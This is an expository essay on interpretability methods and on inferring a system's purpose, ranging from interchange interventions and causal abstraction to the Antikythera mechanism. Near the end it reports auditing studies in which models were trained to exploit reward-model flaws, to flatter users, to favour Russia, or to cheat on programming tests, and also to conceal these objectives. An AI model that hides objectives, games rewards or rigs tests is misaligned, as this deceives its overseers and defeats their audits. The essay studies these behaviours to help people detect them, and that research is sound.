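| What the swapped state holds | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (4, 9, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 16 |
| *b* + *c* | 13 | 17 |
| *a* + *c* | 13 | 13 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 16 | 20 |

The first source can't distinguish *b* + *c* from *a* + *c*, but the second can. Researchers therefore make many swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

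IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the predicted output) / (all swaps)

Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the copied state holds the sum of 4 and 5. The network would also output 12 if the state held the two numbers separately and a later layer added them. To check, a researcher could look for a smaller part of the state that holds only *a*. Swapping that part would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

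### Variables spread across neurons

A network may not keep each variable in a neuron of its own. Suppose the adding network stores *s* and *c* in two neurons, with activations

*n*₁ = 2*s* + *c* and *n*₂ = *s* − 2*c*

and then calculates its output as (3*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 5. The activations are 9 and −3 for the base (1, 2, 3), and 25 and −5 for the source (4, 5, 7). Swapping only the first neuron gives an output of 15.6, and swapping only the second gives 6.4. Neither is the 12 that the hypothesis predicts, although the hypothesis is true.

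The variable *s* is represented by a combination of the two neurons' activations, (2*n*₁ + *n*₂) / 5. A researcher can change this combination from 3 to 9 while holding (*n*₁ − 2*n*₂) / 5, which equals *c*, at 3. Then *n*₁ becomes 21, *n*₂ becomes 3, and the output is 12.

Apart from a change of scale, this amounts to rotating the axes until one lines up with *s*, swapping the value on that axis, and rotating back. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find the rotation. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation so that as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. Because it selects directions for their effect on the output, it can also pick out dormant pathways like the one in the earlier toy network.

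### How Alpaca checks a price

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended this search to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. Alpaca is long out of date, but the study is a clear example of how to compare several algorithms derived from one task. Each prompt gave the model a price range and an amount, with instructions to say yes if the amount was in the range and no otherwise. Alpaca answered 85% correctly.

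Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms, each of which would answer every question correctly. The table gives the highest IIA they found for each and the approximate score with a random rotation.

| Algorithm | What the researchers swapped | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
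| Midpoint | The midpoint of the range, which the algorithm uses to check whether the amount is within half the range's width | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole range | The lower and upper bounds together | 0.72 | 0.60 |

A made-up pair of questions shows how swaps distinguish these algorithms. The base question is whether $4.00 is between $2.00 and $6.00, and the source question is whether $8.00 is between $5.00 and $9.00. The correct answer to both is yes. If the swapped state records only that the amount is above the lower bound, the answer to the base question stays yes, because the amount is above the lower bound in both questions. If the state holds the midpoint of the range, the swap changes it from $4.00 to $7.00. The amount is then $3.00 from the midpoint, more than half the width of the range, so the answer becomes no. The answer also becomes no if the state holds the whole range, because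 $4.00 isn't between $5.00 and $9.00.

The two boundary algorithms were clearly better. The left-boundary algorithm scored slightly higher, but it doesn't specify how Alpaca handles the upper bound, so its score doesn't mean that Alpaca ignores that bound. A hypothesis with fewer variables has fewer ways to fail, and Wu and colleagues also found it harder to align two variables at once. IIA can exceed Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap can replace a faulty state with a good one.

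All these scores are the best of three searches over seven layers and many positions in the text, so they are somewhat inflated and need to be compared with controls. At one location where the algorithm with both boundaries had scored 0.83, a random rotation scored 0.53. In a network of the same design with random weights, the search reached 0.69 at best, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.66.

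The strongest evidence comes from inputs that the search had not used. Wu and colleagues fitted a rotation for the left boundary using only the range from $5.49 to $8.49, where the IIA was 0.94, then tested it on the range from $2.51 to $5.51, where it was 0.95. For the algorithm with both boundaries, the IIA was still 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the question or asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The alignments in the random network scored zero on all such checks. They also scored zero in a second random network, but that result is less informative because two separately trained networks usually arrange their activations differently, so even a genuine alignment would probably fail to transfer.

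The study shows that a boundary check describes Alpaca better than the midpoint or whole-range algorithms do. An even better description may exist, because the researchers could compare only the algorithms they had thought of.

### Networks with known algorithms

Nobody knows exactly how Alpaca judges prices, so researchers can't check the method against a known mechanism. Jonas and Kording could, because they knew how their microprocessor worked. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues made a similar check possible for transformers with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs, such as one that counts how often each letter appears in a text, are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer's layers can do. The compiler decides where each of the program's variables goes in the transformer, so researchers can check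 whether a method finds the right variables in the right places.

A method that works perfectly on a compiled network may fail on a trained one, for example if it relies on variables being separate. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the activations and sets most of the weights to zero. The resulting network does one task and contains almost nothing else. A trained network may store many variables in overlapping directions, do a task in two ways at once, or contain leftovers from early training.

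Rohan Gupta and colleagues made a collection of more realistic test cases, InterpBench, in 2024. They trained transformers by gradient descent to follow known programs. The training rewarded a network when interchange interventions had the effects that the program predicted, and discouraged parts with no assigned role from influencing the output. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks. Unlike ordinary training, however, this training pushes each variable into an assigned place. It also favours methods based on interchange interventions, because the networks learned to respond correctly to them.

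A method that can't find a variable in a compiled network is unlikely to find it in a language model. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the test is easy and the correct algorithm is among the candidates, which may not be true for a model like Alpaca.

### When the mapping does the work

Distributed alignment search looks only for rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function to map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this much freedom makes the test uninformative, because under fairly mild conditions a network that solves a task passes as an implementation of any algorithm that solves the same task.

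Their main conditions are that different inputs always produce different states, that every layer has states leading to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. Suppose the network adds *a*, *b* and *c* in some unknown way, and a researcher wants to show that it starts with *b* + *c*. The proof gives the researcher a recipe:

1. Every input has its own state, so the state is enough to identify the input. The mapping can look up the input and calculate *b* + *c* for itself.
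2. The mapping puts this value on one axis and keeps the identity of the input on the others.
3. After the swap, the axes show a combination that no real input produces, namely a *b* + *c* of 12 together with the identity of (1, 2, 3).
4. To continue the run, the researcher has to turn this combination back into activations. The mapping may assign it any unused state, so the researcher picks one that the later layers turn into 13.

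The network then outputs 13, as predicted, even if it never adds *b* and *c*. The mapping added them, and it also used information about the later layers to select the state. Unused states are plentiful because activations can vary continuously, whereas the possible inputs can be listed one by one.

The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found some by training. In one experiment, a language model had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They used a reversible neural network as the mapping and tried it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%, even though they can't do the task.

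Restricting the mapping to rotations avoids this result, because a rotation can't look up an input and calculate something new from it. In the largest of these Pythia models, the IIA with a rotation roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. With the most flexible mapping, the IIA was nearly perfect throughout, so it didn't show when the model had learned anything.

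The restriction is justified only if the network stores the variable in a form that a rotation can isolate. Researchers often make this linear assumption, and have found many variables stored that way, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of others that are not. If a search with rotations fails, the variable might be missing or might be stored in an unusual form. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption in the Pythia case, but admit that they can't justify this formally. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can contribute to the result.

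They recommend deciding case by case. Someone with good reason to expect a linear form can use a linear mapping, and anyone else has to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks were one response. Running the same search on a random network is a similar control here.

Held-out inputs also help if they differ enough from those used in the search. The flexible mappings worked on new sentences containing familiar names, but the IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in the search. The mappings had presumably learned facts about particular names, whereas a variable for word order should work for any name. Wu and colleagues' change of price range was also a good test, because a check on the lower bound should work for any range.

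A more detailed prediction would also help. If a theory specifies in advance what form the variable takes, as Shai and colleagues' theory specified the pattern of beliefs for Mess3, fewer search results can count as a match.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

The mappings in Sutter and colleagues' proof are extremely complicated, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that simple explanations can conflict too. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list every circuit in it, meaning every subset of units and connections that leads from the inputs to the output.

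They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when they removed the rest of the network. When they read each unit in these circuits as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, they found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), in a total of 159 mappings.

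A smaller, invented network shows how this can happen. It has four hidden units:

| Inputs *a*, *b* | Unit 1: *a* + *b* | Unit 2: max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | Unit 3: max(0, *a* − *b*) | Unit 4: max(0, *b* − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Its output is

½(unit 1 − 2 × unit 2) + ½(unit 3 + unit 4)

and any output above ¼ counts as a 1. Units 1 and 2 are enough by themselves. They give 0, ½, ½ and 0 for the four inputs, and they implement the rule "at least one, but not both". Units 3 and 4 give the same four numbers and implement the rule "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". Someone who tested only the first pair would report one algorithm, and someone who tested only the second would report another. Each would have found a circuit that gives every answer correctly.

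A single unit can also have more than one interpretation. Unit 1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. If we count anything above 0 as true, it computes OR, and if we count only 2 as true, it computes AND. Both interpretations are consistent with the full network's output, because units 3 and 4 already determine that output.

Both circuits are real, and the network uses both, with each supplying half of the output. It would be a mistake to call either one *the* mechanism. Checking only whether the answers are right doesn't show this, but comparing the exact outputs would, because the full network outputs 1 where each pair alone outputs ½.

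More units made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 starting from algorithms. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to four operations. This fits the idea that more demanding tasks leave fewer suitable mechanisms, though many explanations remained.

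Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, so their numbers overstate the problem for someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses. The location does matter to someone who wants to edit the network. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to catch a false explanation, whereas Alpaca's price task has millions of inputs on which a wrong algorithm can fail.

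The problem may not disappear in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three much smaller layers, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

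### Checking the steps in between

IIA compares outputs, so an algorithm can score well without matching each step of the network's calculation. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the steps directly. At each stage, a researcher translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables and checks them against the values the algorithm predicts. The researcher also replaces a stage of the network with the matching stage of the algorithm, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the final answer stays the same.

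They require both checks for single stages and also for all the stages up to a given point, because small errors can add up. If each of ten stages is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, the whole algorithm may be wrong on 10%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied these checks to a small transformer that decides whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Each condition has the form "this or that", and each problem has ten conditions and at most five true-or-false variables. The network's first layer identified the conditions, and its second layer tested different assignments of true and false to the variables. This crude method is good enough because five variables have only 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments. Someone predicting the mechanism from the task might have expected the network to use one of the efficient methods that computer scientists know for this kind of problem. That prediction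 would have been wrong because it considered the problem in general and not the small version that the network had to solve.

The translation from activations to variables is a kind of probe, so it needs limits for the same reason that Sutter and colleagues' mappings do.

Intervening on parts in different combinations can also show how they are organised. Hu and colleagues give an example from the mouse brain. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor region on both sides of its brain stay active in a pattern that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the pattern was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. Similarly, the invented XOR network still gives every answer correctly when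 either pair of units is removed, but not when both are, so each pair can compensate for the loss of the other.

### Comparing separately trained networks

Researchers can also narrow down the possible explanations by retraining the network from different random starting weights and repeating the whole analysis. A mechanism that the task and design favour should turn up often, while a match that depends on an accident of one network's weights is unlikely to recur. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across runs, at any level of detail. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across language models of different sizes, although different components carried it out. Two runs can disagree even when both analyses are correct. For example, small changes in the starting weights can switch a network from one method of modular addition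 to another.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first describing it. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour they are studying. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, there should be no consistent difference. Their score, called congruity, is 1 when the comparisons come out even and 0 when each network always resembles its own variants more.

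They first tested this on transformers with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 networks for each program. Networks that shared a program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

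Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This result is encouraging because these models learned the task from ordinary text, without a compiler arranging their variables.

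The method still depends on some of the assumptions it might have replaced. To make variants of a language model, Sun and Toneva had to know which components were outside the relevant circuit, and they took that from the earlier studies. They also measured similarity by how well a linear transformation maps one network's activations onto the other's, so two networks that store the same variables in different non-linear forms could appear to use different algorithms. A high score shows only that two networks work alike, so researchers still have to find out how one of them works.

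## When the purpose is unknown

Researchers who compare algorithms that a network might be using usually know its task, because they chose it. An archaeologist who digs up a machine may know neither what it was for nor how it worked, and have to infer both from the same remains.

Suppose the machine is a rusted box in which one wheel moves the next after 12 steps, and that wheel moves a third after 20. The guess that it added up British money explains both numbers, because until 1971 there were 12 pence in a shilling and 20 shillings in a pound. The guess that it was a clock explains only the 12. A wheel with ten positions would have been a weaker clue to the machine's purpose, since machines that count almost anything have one.

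This kind of reasoning compares whole packages of purpose and mechanism:

P(purpose, mechanism | remains) ∝ P(purpose) × P(mechanism | purpose) × P(remains | mechanism)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor is the probability that someone with that purpose would build that mechanism. Details that are hard to make or unlikely to arise by chance help most in identifying the purpose, because they are improbable under nearly every purpose but one.

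### The Antikythera mechanism

In 1901 a Roman shipwreck near the Greek island of Antikythera yielded the remains of a geared bronze machine from about the end of the second century BC. *Gears from the Greeks* (Price, 1974) described the machine as a calendar computer. *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues, 2006) lists 82 fragments containing 30 gears, many of them incomplete.

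One train of gears links the Sun's motion to the Moon's. Each pair of meshed gears multiplies the speed by the teeth on the driving gear divided by the teeth on the driven one:

64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19 ≈ 13.36842

In 19 years the Moon overtakes the Sun 235 times and the Sun goes round the sky 19 times, so the Moon makes 235 + 19 = 254 circuits. The American Mathematical Society's *The Antikythera Mechanism I* gives the true number of circuits per year as 13.368267. With perfect gears, the Moon's pointer would have drifted by only about one degree in 18 years.

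The gear with 127 teeth is the best clue in this train. A craftsman can mark out 128 teeth by halving a circle seven times, but 127 is prime and much more awkward. Someone who needed half of 254 had a good reason to take the extra trouble, because 128 teeth would make the ratio 256/19 and put the pointer about 38° off after one year.

This argument depends on counting the teeth correctly. *Price's Metonic Gear Train* notes that Price argued with the physicist Charalambos Karakalos about the tooth counts of various gears. An investigator who chose 127 over 128 because it fit the astronomy couldn't then cite the 127 as evidence that the machine made astronomical calculations. Freeth and colleagues estimated most counts by fitting evenly spaced teeth to the tips visible in X-ray scans.

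The inscriptions provide a separate check. According to Scientific American's *An Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculation Machine Reveals New Secrets*, the philologist Albert Rehm found the numbers 19, 76 and 223 on a fragment in 1905–06. 76 refers to a Greek refinement of the 19-year cycle, and 223 is the number of lunar months in the Saros, a cycle after which very similar eclipses recur. A century later, Freeth and colleagues worked out from 48 surviving marks that a spiral dial on the back had 223 divisions. Some divisions carry a Greek letter for the Moon or the Sun, whichever an eclipse would darken. The 16 surviving groups of letters exactly match the order of real eclipses from 121 possible starting dates between 400 and 1 BC.

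In earlier models of the Antikythera mechanism, a large gear at the back had no function. Freeth and colleagues reconstructed it with 223 teeth and two functions. It helps turn the eclipse dial, and it carries a pair of gears joined by a pin and a slot. The centres of these two gears are about a millimetre apart, so the second speeds up and slows down as the first drives it. The Moon's speed also varies, because its orbit is an ellipse. Researchers had noticed the pin and slot before but had not accepted them as a lunar mechanism.

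To imitate the Moon correctly, the large gear has to follow the apogee, the point where the Moon is farthest from the Earth, which itself moves slowly round the sky. The Moon returns to its apogee 239 times in 223 lunar months. Subtracting those returns from its circuits of the sky gives the apogee's turns per year:

(254 − 239 × 235/223) / 19 = 477 / 4,237 = (9 × 53) / (19 × 223)

This is one turn in about 8.9 years. Since 53 and 223 are both prime, a gear train that produces this exact ratio needs gears with tooth counts that are multiples of them. The machine has two gears with 53 teeth, another awkward number, and their effects cancel before the motion reaches the eclipse dial. A maker who wanted only that dial could have left out both factors of 53.

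| Detail | Calendar and average Moon | The same, plus eclipses | The same, plus the Moon's changing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127-tooth gear | Explained | Explained | Explained |
| 223 divisions with eclipse letters | Not explained | Explained | Explained |
| Pin and slot | Not explained | Not explained | Explained |
| Two 53-tooth gears | Not explained | Not explained | Explained |
| Loose gear in fragment D | Not explained | Not explained | Not explained |

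A longer list of purposes can always explain more, so an added purpose is convincing only if it explains something besides the detail that suggested it. The pin and slot suggest that the maker wanted to show the Moon's changing speed, and this purpose also explains the number 53.

Much remained uncertain even after these matches. The reconstruction includes several gears that nobody has found. The inscriptions mention the points where planets appear to change direction, but any gears for the planets are lost. Voulgaris, Mouratidis and Vossinakis argue in *A Revision for the Draconic Gearing of the Antikythera Mechanism* (2024) that the mechanism once had gears for the draconic month, the time the Moon takes to return to the same crossing of the plane of the Earth's orbit. Eclipses happen only near such crossings. Their proposal involves fragment D, whose gear had no place in the 2006 model.

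The gears also give little evidence of why anyone wanted the machine. Greeks used calendars to time farm work and religious festivals, and ancient people often treated eclipses as omens. The same gear ratios would have suited a priest, a teacher or a rich collector.

### Can reverse engineering reveal a history of selection?

Haufe's *Perverse Engineering* (2008) argues that this kind of inference fails for living things. Evolutionary psychologists and others use reverse engineering to find out whether natural selection favoured a trait and, if so, why. According to Haufe, it can't answer either question because it falsely assumes that all traits selected for a particular function share some nontrivial properties.

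A tortoise's shell, a hare's speed and a moth's camouflage may each have spread because they protected animals from predators, but they have little else in common, so a biologist has no checklist for recognising traits that evolved for protection. A trait's present usefulness can also be misleading about why it evolved. As Lauder (1993) explains, Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba used the word "exaptation" for a trait that arose under different selective pressures from those that maintain it now. Feathers, for instance, may have kept dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly.

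Haufe's objection is a good one against anyone who asserts a trait's purpose just from looking at it, but it has less force against a comparison of specific hypotheses. The argument about the Antikythera mechanism requires only that 223 divisions marked with eclipses are much more probable if the maker wanted to predict eclipses than if he didn't. It doesn't matter to this argument that the bronze machine shares few physical properties with a Babylonian eclipse table.

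Artefacts are also easier to interpret than organisms because part of their history is usually recorded. Nobody doubts that a person designed the Antikythera mechanism, since no other known process makes trains of bronze gears. Its inscriptions name some of the cycles it displays, and Ptolemy's later writings preserve some of Hipparchos's estimates for the Moon's irregular motion. Without such records, the method can fail on a plain object. For example, a flat, heavy stone from the same shipwreck as the mechanism could have been a weight, a doorstop or ballast.

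A trained network falls between the two. We know training shaped the network as a whole, but we don't know that it kept every part for a reason, as the leftover ostrich units in ResNet-50 showed. Researchers who have the training data and saved copies of the network can investigate what training reinforced. Someone who has only the finished weights is in much the same position as Haufe's biologist, and can't repeat the training to check a guess about it.

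### One behaviour, opposite goals

When the system is an agent, its purpose may be a goal, and even complete knowledge of its behaviour doesn't reveal that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. The reward function, *R*, gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns those numbers into a policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to find a planner and a reward function for which *p*(*R*) = π.

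Suppose that Maria can take an apple or a cake, and always takes the cake.

| Planner | Reward for apple | Reward for cake | What Maria takes | What a helpful friend should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever has the highest reward | 0 | 1 | Cake | Cake |
| Takes whatever has the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | Cake | Apple |
| Takes cake regardless of the rewards | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either |
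| Takes whatever is nearest, here the cake | 1 | 0 | Cake | Apple |

Moving the cake across the room would test the last explanation. But no experiment on her choices can distinguish the rational Maria from the anti-rational one, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves every choice the same. The indifferent Maria can also match any behaviour, if her planner simply lists what she does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

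The friend can't avoid the problem by being cautious. If rewards may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, bringing the wrong food can leave Maria 2 worse off than bringing the right food. Tossing a coin reduces the greatest expected loss to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the more general result that whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

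Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The simplest explanation of Maria's behaviour is then the shortest program that outputs any planner and reward that fit it. With a few extra lines, that program can compute her policy and output a planner that always follows it, with a reward of zero for everything. This empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. A few extra lines can also reverse the sign of both the planner and the reward, so an opposite goal is nearly as simple as the original.

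These steps assume a reasonable programming language, because a strange enough language could make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. They call this argument a conjecture, and I think it is the weaker part of their case, because a long account of someone's goals and biases could still be the shortest way to generate behaviour as complicated as a human's. The reversed goal remains a problem whether or not the conjecture is true.

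Observers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as acting sensibly. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often:

P(cake) = *e*^(β*r*꜀) / (*e*^(β*r*꜀) + *e*^(β*r*ₐ))

Here *r*꜀ and *r*ₐ are the rewards for the cake and the apple, and β measures how reliably Maria chooses what she wants. If she chooses the cake 80% of the time, then β(*r*꜀ − *r*ₐ) = ln 4, or about 1.39. She prefers the cake if β is positive and the apple if β is negative. Observing more choices gives a better estimate of this product but no information about the sign of β.

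Assuming a positive β rules out the anti-rational Maria, but it gives the wrong answer when mistakes are systematic. If Maria wants apples but always grabs the nearest food, which happens to be cake, a noisily rational model will imply that she prefers cake. A better model might assume that people sometimes choose by convenience, or that what they say after calm reflection is evidence of what they want. These assumptions are plausible and people often agree on them, but they don't follow from the observed choices alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also accepts that rewards generally can't be identified robustly from demonstrations.

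Looking inside the agent helps with some of these cases. For example, it could show whether a robot compares stored numbers or just reaches for the nearest object. But suppose the robot stores 1 for cake and 0 for apple, and takes whichever has the larger number. We could call the numbers benefits and the robot rational, or call them harms and the robot self-destructive. An interchange intervention that swapped the numbers would make it take the apple, which fits both descriptions. To choose between them, we would need other evidence, such as what training rewarded or how the robot uses the numbers elsewhere.

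The reconstruction of the Antikythera mechanism also depends on a normative assumption. Because the gears represent the Moon so accurately, archaeologists reasonably assume that the maker intended them to, although a maker who tried to misrepresent the Moon and failed could have cut the same gears.

### Auditing a model with a concealed objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover a purpose deliberately hidden in a language model. They trained the model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the networks that score answers during training in place of human raters. The training data included invented documents describing these flaws, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model learned to act on them. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

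Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its training had involved. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. Their evidence came from sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

This was joint inference, like the argument about the gears. Taken alone, putting chocolate in an unsuitable recipe is just an odd habit. Each odd habit could have a separate explanation, but pleasing a flawed scoring system explains many of them at once. The link between the habits and reward models came from the invented documents and could not have been inferred from the recipes alone.

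With only four teams, the result is weak evidence about which type of access matters most, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes AI systems that can repeat the investigation many times. A single agent with tools for conversation, data analysis and interpretability found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early hypothesis and neglected others. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both important. The developers had used the same game to improve the agent, so success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

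### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested automated auditing on more than one model. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Some were obvious, such as flattering every user, and others appeared only in particular circumstances, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

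They planted each behaviour in some models by fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by fine-tuning on invented documents that described it. They then discouraged confessions, either by training the model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour or by using a method called KTO, which also penalised answers that confessed. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of discouraging confessions produced 56 models.

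The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. The investigator could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with chat alone and with four of the additional tools. For the middle three entries, a helper model also wrote varied prompts.

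| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues plain text outside a conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Researchers alter the activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

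User sampling, in which a model writes the user's side of a conversation, worked well on models that praised Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting rarely revealed this behaviour, because an investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But the users these models invented said they worked there. The investigator then made the same claim and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users revealed something about the conversations or documents used in training, which suggested what to test.

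Looking inside the models helped less. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the average success rate was 40.2% with chat alone and 46.9% with tools that used activations. Honesty steering reduced success because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

Even good evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook the enthusiasm for a desire to please the user.

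Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of such evidence. Their scores also measure whether the investigator can describe a behaviour, which is easier than explaining it. "Becomes more enthusiastic" counts as a correct answer even if nobody knows what purpose the enthusiasm serves or which parts of the model produce it.

### Are planted purposes easier to find?

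A planted purpose is probably easier to find than one that emerged gradually from ordinary training. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activations, according to work by Julian Minder and colleagues that Sheshadri and colleagues cite. A purpose that emerged gradually might be spread more widely. An auditor in a game also knows that there is something to find and that a short description will be enough. An ordinary model may have no hidden purpose, or several partial ones that no single sentence describes.

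The way researchers plant a behaviour can also make it easier to find. Text completion, which asks a model for more text like its training documents, succeeded in over 80% of attempts on models that had learned from documents. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on models with the same behaviours that had learned from conversations and had KTO training. In the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the training method can make this much difference, the success rate on planted behaviours is a poor estimate of the success rate on behaviours that weren't planted.

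On the other hand, the researchers deliberately made these models secretive. A tendency that arises in ordinary training may appear openly, because nothing has taught the model to hide it. Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with each model it examined. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, and in Claude 4 it found an unplanted one, a tendency for long conversations to drift towards spiritual themes. Researchers can't calculate a similar success rate for Claude 4, because nobody knows how many other tendencies the agent missed.

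## When the purpose is disputed

The people who planted hidden objectives in language models could tell auditors afterwards whether their findings were correct. Nobody can similarly settle what an ordinary language model is for. People who agree on every stage of its training still disagree about whether it is for predicting text, helping users, winning approval or playing characters. Each answer leads to different expectations about its internals.

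### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, discusses a coin-checking device that an American company built to accept US quarters in a soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the device into a state that Dennett calls Q. Some worthless metal discs do the same, and accepting them is an error. Someone then ships the device to Panama. Quarter-balboa coins minted there between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device accepts them just as readily. Although nothing inside it has changed, accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is an error.

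Dennett, following Millikan, thinks when the function changes depends on why the device is in Panama. If the holder of the local soft-drink franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and it gains the new function only when somebody puts it to use. Inspecting the device wouldn't show which function it has, because it could be physically identical to one that the Panamanian government had specially ordered.

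Dennett applies the same reasoning to people, but philosophers such as Fodor and John Searle reject this. They agree that a coin detector gets its purpose from its makers and users, but hold that what a human thought is about doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Someone who only wants to know how the device works can set that argument aside and ask whether the two purposes predict different parts. In this case they don't, because both lead us to expect something that responds to weight, size or metal, and neither requires a part that reads the writing on the coin.

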